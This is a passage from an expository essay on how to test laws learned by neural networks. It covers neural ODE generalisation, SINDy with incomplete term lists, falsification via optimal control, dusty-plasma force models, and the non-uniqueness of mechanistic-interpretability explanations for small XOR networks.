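Of the four networks, the plain neural ODE had the lowest error on familiar starting conditions and the highest on new ones, so choosing by the fit to familiar motion would have selected the network that generalised worst. MPINeuralODE had the highest error on familiar starting conditions and the lowest on new ones.

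The improvement is less impressive as evidence that the method could find an unknown law. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that MPINeuralODE needs no knowledge of the governing equations, but its physics penalty measures the distance from the true Lotka–Volterra vector field. The wider range of starting points also included populations close to extinction, which were absent from the plain model's training data. The test starting points came from that same wide range, so for MPINeuralODE they were held-out data from within its training range.

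It is useful to measure drift in $H$ as well as forecast error because they detect different mistakes. If a model doubles both rates of change, the populations follow the right loops in half the time, so the forecast soon fails even though $H$ stays constant. A model whose populations spiral slowly inward may forecast well for a while, but the drift in $H$ reveals the error.

The drift also shows how far all four networks were from the true law. $H$ is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.60 at the equilibrium, so a model that moved the populations from $(1, 1)$ to the equilibrium at once and left them there would have a drift of 0.70, lower than any of the four. A few bad forecasts may dominate the averages, and the drift depends on the arbitrary constant in $H$. Still, a drift of 0.926 does little to support the claim that MPINeuralODE recovered the closed loops.

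Yang and colleagues present long-range accuracy as a third measure, but their values for it are identical to the errors on new starts, so the table contains only two independent tests. They do give a good reason for wanting long forecasts. If the learned vector field is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ along the forecast, and $L$ limits how quickly the true field changes from one state to another, the forecast error after time $t$ is at most

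$$\frac{e^{Lt} - 1}{L}\,\epsilon.$$

With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 0.017 after one time unit and 1.47 after five. A long forecast can therefore reveal an error too small to notice in a short one, but only at states the forecast passes through, and a forecast that follows a closed loop reaches no new states after the first lap.

When a system has several basins, the choice of starting states also matters. Göring and colleagues therefore tested their models from a grid of starting states covering the basins. One of their measures compares how much time the real and modelled systems spend in each part of the state space. Another is the share of starting states from which the model's long-term behaviour is of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. If a model misses an attractor whose basin fills 40% of the tested region, at least 40% of the starting states count as failures.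 They did not rely on squared forecast error, which is misleading for chaotic systems because a tiny error in the starting state eventually ruins even a perfect model's forecast.

Strong assumptions can let a model generalize to a basin absent from its training data. Göring and colleagues prove that SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, can recover the whole law from a single recording if the list contains the right terms and the recording does not satisfy certain algebraic equations. In a simulated system with two repeating cycles, SINDy could recover the law from one cycle but not from the other, because the other satisfies an algebraic equation, as the frictionless spring's ellipse does.

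Leaving out one term can undo this. For the oscillator with two resting positions, let $s = x - 1$ be the distance from the right-hand one. The part of the acceleration that depends on position is then

$$x - x^3 = -2s - 3s^2 - s^3.$$

If the list of candidate terms stops at squares, the formula $-2s - 3s^2$ can still fit a recording made close to $x = 1$ very well. At $s = 0.1$, it gives $-0.230$ instead of $-0.231$. At the other resting position, where $s = -2$, it gives $-8$ instead of zero. One release from there would reveal the mistake, while more releases near $x = 1$ would mostly agree with the wrong formula.

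### Searching for a failure

Hand-picked or random starts may miss the conditions under which a model fails. Engineers have a similar problem when they test control systems, and they often use a computer to search for inputs that make the system break a requirement. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, guide this search with a learned law:

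1. Run the real system on an input and record what happens.
2. Train a neural ODE on all the recordings so far.
3. Use symbolic regression to turn the neural ODE into a formula.
4. Calculate the input for which the formula predicts the worst violation of the requirement. This is an optimal-control problem, which means choosing an input over time so as to make some quantity as small or as large as possible.
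5. Run the real system on that input. If it breaks the requirement, stop. If not, add the recording to the training data and return to step 2.

The quantity in step 4 is the margin by which the system meets the requirement. If a position has to stay below 3 and peaks at 2.8, the margin is 0.2. If it peaks at 3.1, the margin is $-0.1$, and the system has failed.

The test system was a magnet hovering above a coil, with a neural network controlling the current. Whenever the magnet strayed too far from its target position, it had to return within two seconds and stay close for one second. In ten repetitions, the method always found an input that broke this requirement, after an average of 3.0 runs of the system. Nine other methods averaged between 2.0 and 386 runs in the version of the benchmark that let them choose the input freely. With a looser tolerance, the new method averaged 2.4 runs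 and the best competitor 30.9. On a third, harder requirement, the method succeeded in six of ten attempts, each limited to ten runs. One competitor succeeded every time but needed more than 160 runs on average.

Each round tests the learned law by using it to predict what will happen under an extreme input that nobody has tried. In one case, the predicted margin was $-2.13$ and the measured one was $-2.014$. The experiments also gave a reason to test an extracted formula by simulating it. The formula that best matched the neural ODE's rates of change had a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 23 followed the recorded motion better when simulated.

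However, the method searches for cases where the magnet fails its requirement, so it can miss large errors in the learned law wherever the requirement is safely met. Kötz and colleagues also report that when the method needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimiser had not found a solution. The small number of runs is therefore weak evidence that the law was accurate.

To test a law, a researcher could search for the input on which two fitted models disagree most. For example, the spring laws $-4x$ and $-4x + 2(1 - x^2 - v^2/4)$ both fit the release from 1 cm. If the spring is released from rest at $x_0$, their initial accelerations differ by $2|1 - x_0^2|$, which is 1.5 cm/s² at 0.5 cm and 6 cm/s² at 2 cm. If the apparatus can stretch the spring by at most 2 cm, the best choice is therefore 2 cm. The result would eliminate at least one of these two laws. Laws that nobody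 had fitted could remain, including those whose extra term is zero on both recordings.

### Checking against another kind of measurement

More recordings of the motion can test only what affects the motion. When a learned component has a physical meaning, researchers can also compare it with what they know by other means. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues did this for the forces in a dusty plasma, for which nobody had an exact law, in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023).

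The comparison of the grains' masses, mentioned earlier, estimated the masses in two ways. Gas slows a small sphere at a rate inversely proportional to its diameter, so the learned drag gives the diameter, which gives the mass when combined with the material's density. The test is sensitive because mass grows as the cube of the diameter, so a drag rate 10% too high would make the mass 25% too low.

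The other way to estimate the masses uses the interaction force. Two grains at the same height push on each other equally, so the ratio of their learned accelerations gives the ratio of their masses, which was 2.6 for one pair. Fitting a formula for screened repulsion to every pair then gave all the masses and charges. These masses agreed closely with the ones from drag. They would have differed if training had moved part of the drag into the force from the surroundings, because that would have changed the masses from drag but not the masses from the interaction.

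This agreement is a test of internal consistency, since all three networks trained together on the same recordings. The motion doesn't determine the overall scale of the masses and charges. The acceleration of grain $i$ is proportional to $q_iq_j/m_i$, so dividing every mass by 4 and every charge by 2 leaves the accelerations unchanged. Yu and colleagues fixed the scale with the manufacturer's average mass of 1.65 nanograms. They also report that the masses agree with the grains' sizes measured under an optical microscope. The manufacturer's figure and the microscope measurements are stronger checks than the internal comparison, because a bias in the networks could not have affected them.

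Yu and colleagues then tested whether their method could have produced the surprising results by itself. One of these results concerned the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion between grains. Theory makes it a property of the plasma alone, but in the experiment it varied by almost a factor of three between pairs of small and large grains. The researchers simulated 15 grains that obeyed the simple theory, added measurement noise, and ran the same analysis:

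| Quantity | Value in the simulation | Value the method returned |
|---|---|---|
| Screening length | 0.80 mm for all pairs | 0.48 to 0.52 mm |
| Exponent relating charge to mass | 1/3 | 0.31 |

In the simulation, the method did not produce a strong dependence on size where none existed, so the variation in the experiment is probably real. But it underestimated the screening length by about 35%, even though the model accounted for 99.89% of the variation in the simulated accelerations. Yu and colleagues attribute this error to the wakes of ions beneath the grains, which the fitted formula leaves out. The values from that formula are therefore effective values, not direct measurements of the plasma.

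The experiment's error bars came from ten models, each trained with a different tenth of the recording left out. Yu and colleagues note that these bars exclude the model's bias, a limitation of retraining in general. Better support for the screening result comes from another experiment they cite, in which researchers studied small vibrations of dust grains and also found that the screening length grew with grain size.

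Yu and colleagues cite no such confirmation for the relation between charge and mass, whose exponent rose to 0.80 at the highest pressure. The dependence on pressure suggests collisions between ions and gas atoms, but they point out that collisions should push the exponent below one third. The simulation makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the method, but doesn't explain the result. A direct measurement of the charge on grains of different sizes would be a better test of the claim.

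### Explaining the network and explaining nature

All these tests check whether nature follows the function that a network has learned. Which function the network computes is a separate question. It is easy to answer for a component with its own output, because a researcher can feed in any inputs and record the results. These results can confirm that a network that models springs computes a particular formula, even if that formula is wrong about springs.

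Researchers also want to know how a transformer computes its output, and several explanations may fit even when they can see every weight. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by a simpler algorithm that its parts carry out. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations.

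In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this in more than one way:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same output, but they can reach it through different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, for example, both brackets equal 1 in the top formula and 0 in the bottom one. It therefore seems possible to look inside the network and see which formula it uses.

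Méloux and colleagues tried two standard methods of explaining a trained network. One first finds a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs with everything else removed, and then assigns a logical operation to each unit in it. With this method, they found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent assignments each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for units that perform its intermediate steps. Researchers check a match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the units, and comparing the outputs. This demanding test is similar to the overwriting of activations in the study of oscillators by Kantamneni and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms by hand and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

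As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

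These totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm again if it also matches other units. Counting each algorithm only once would give a far smaller number, since their search lists 56 formulas for XOR of the permitted depth. But the explanation would still not be unique, because both algorithms they tried by hand passed the test perfectly.

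Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They cite a dispute from 2023 and 2024 in which Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activations can switch on pathways the network does not normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the explanations were still useful for prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not support the claim that a transformer forecasts orbits by calculating forces if an explanation based on ellipses would pass the same tests. Vafa and colleagues avoided this difficulty with their inductive bias probe, which tests behaviour instead of activations.

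Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. They see more promise in stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. They accept that large models trained on rich data may behave differently from the tiny ones they tested, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. They also consider that no test may ever give a unique answer, and compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, the two descriptions that Fu and colleagues looked for in their trained networks.

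The ambiguity matters less to a physicist than the small network's 45,702 explanations suggest, because all of them describe the same function, XOR. If a network's output is an acceleration, a researcher can compare it with experiments without knowing which units produced it. If two circuits always give the same acceleration, observations of planets could not distinguish them, and the law would be equally right or wrong in both cases.
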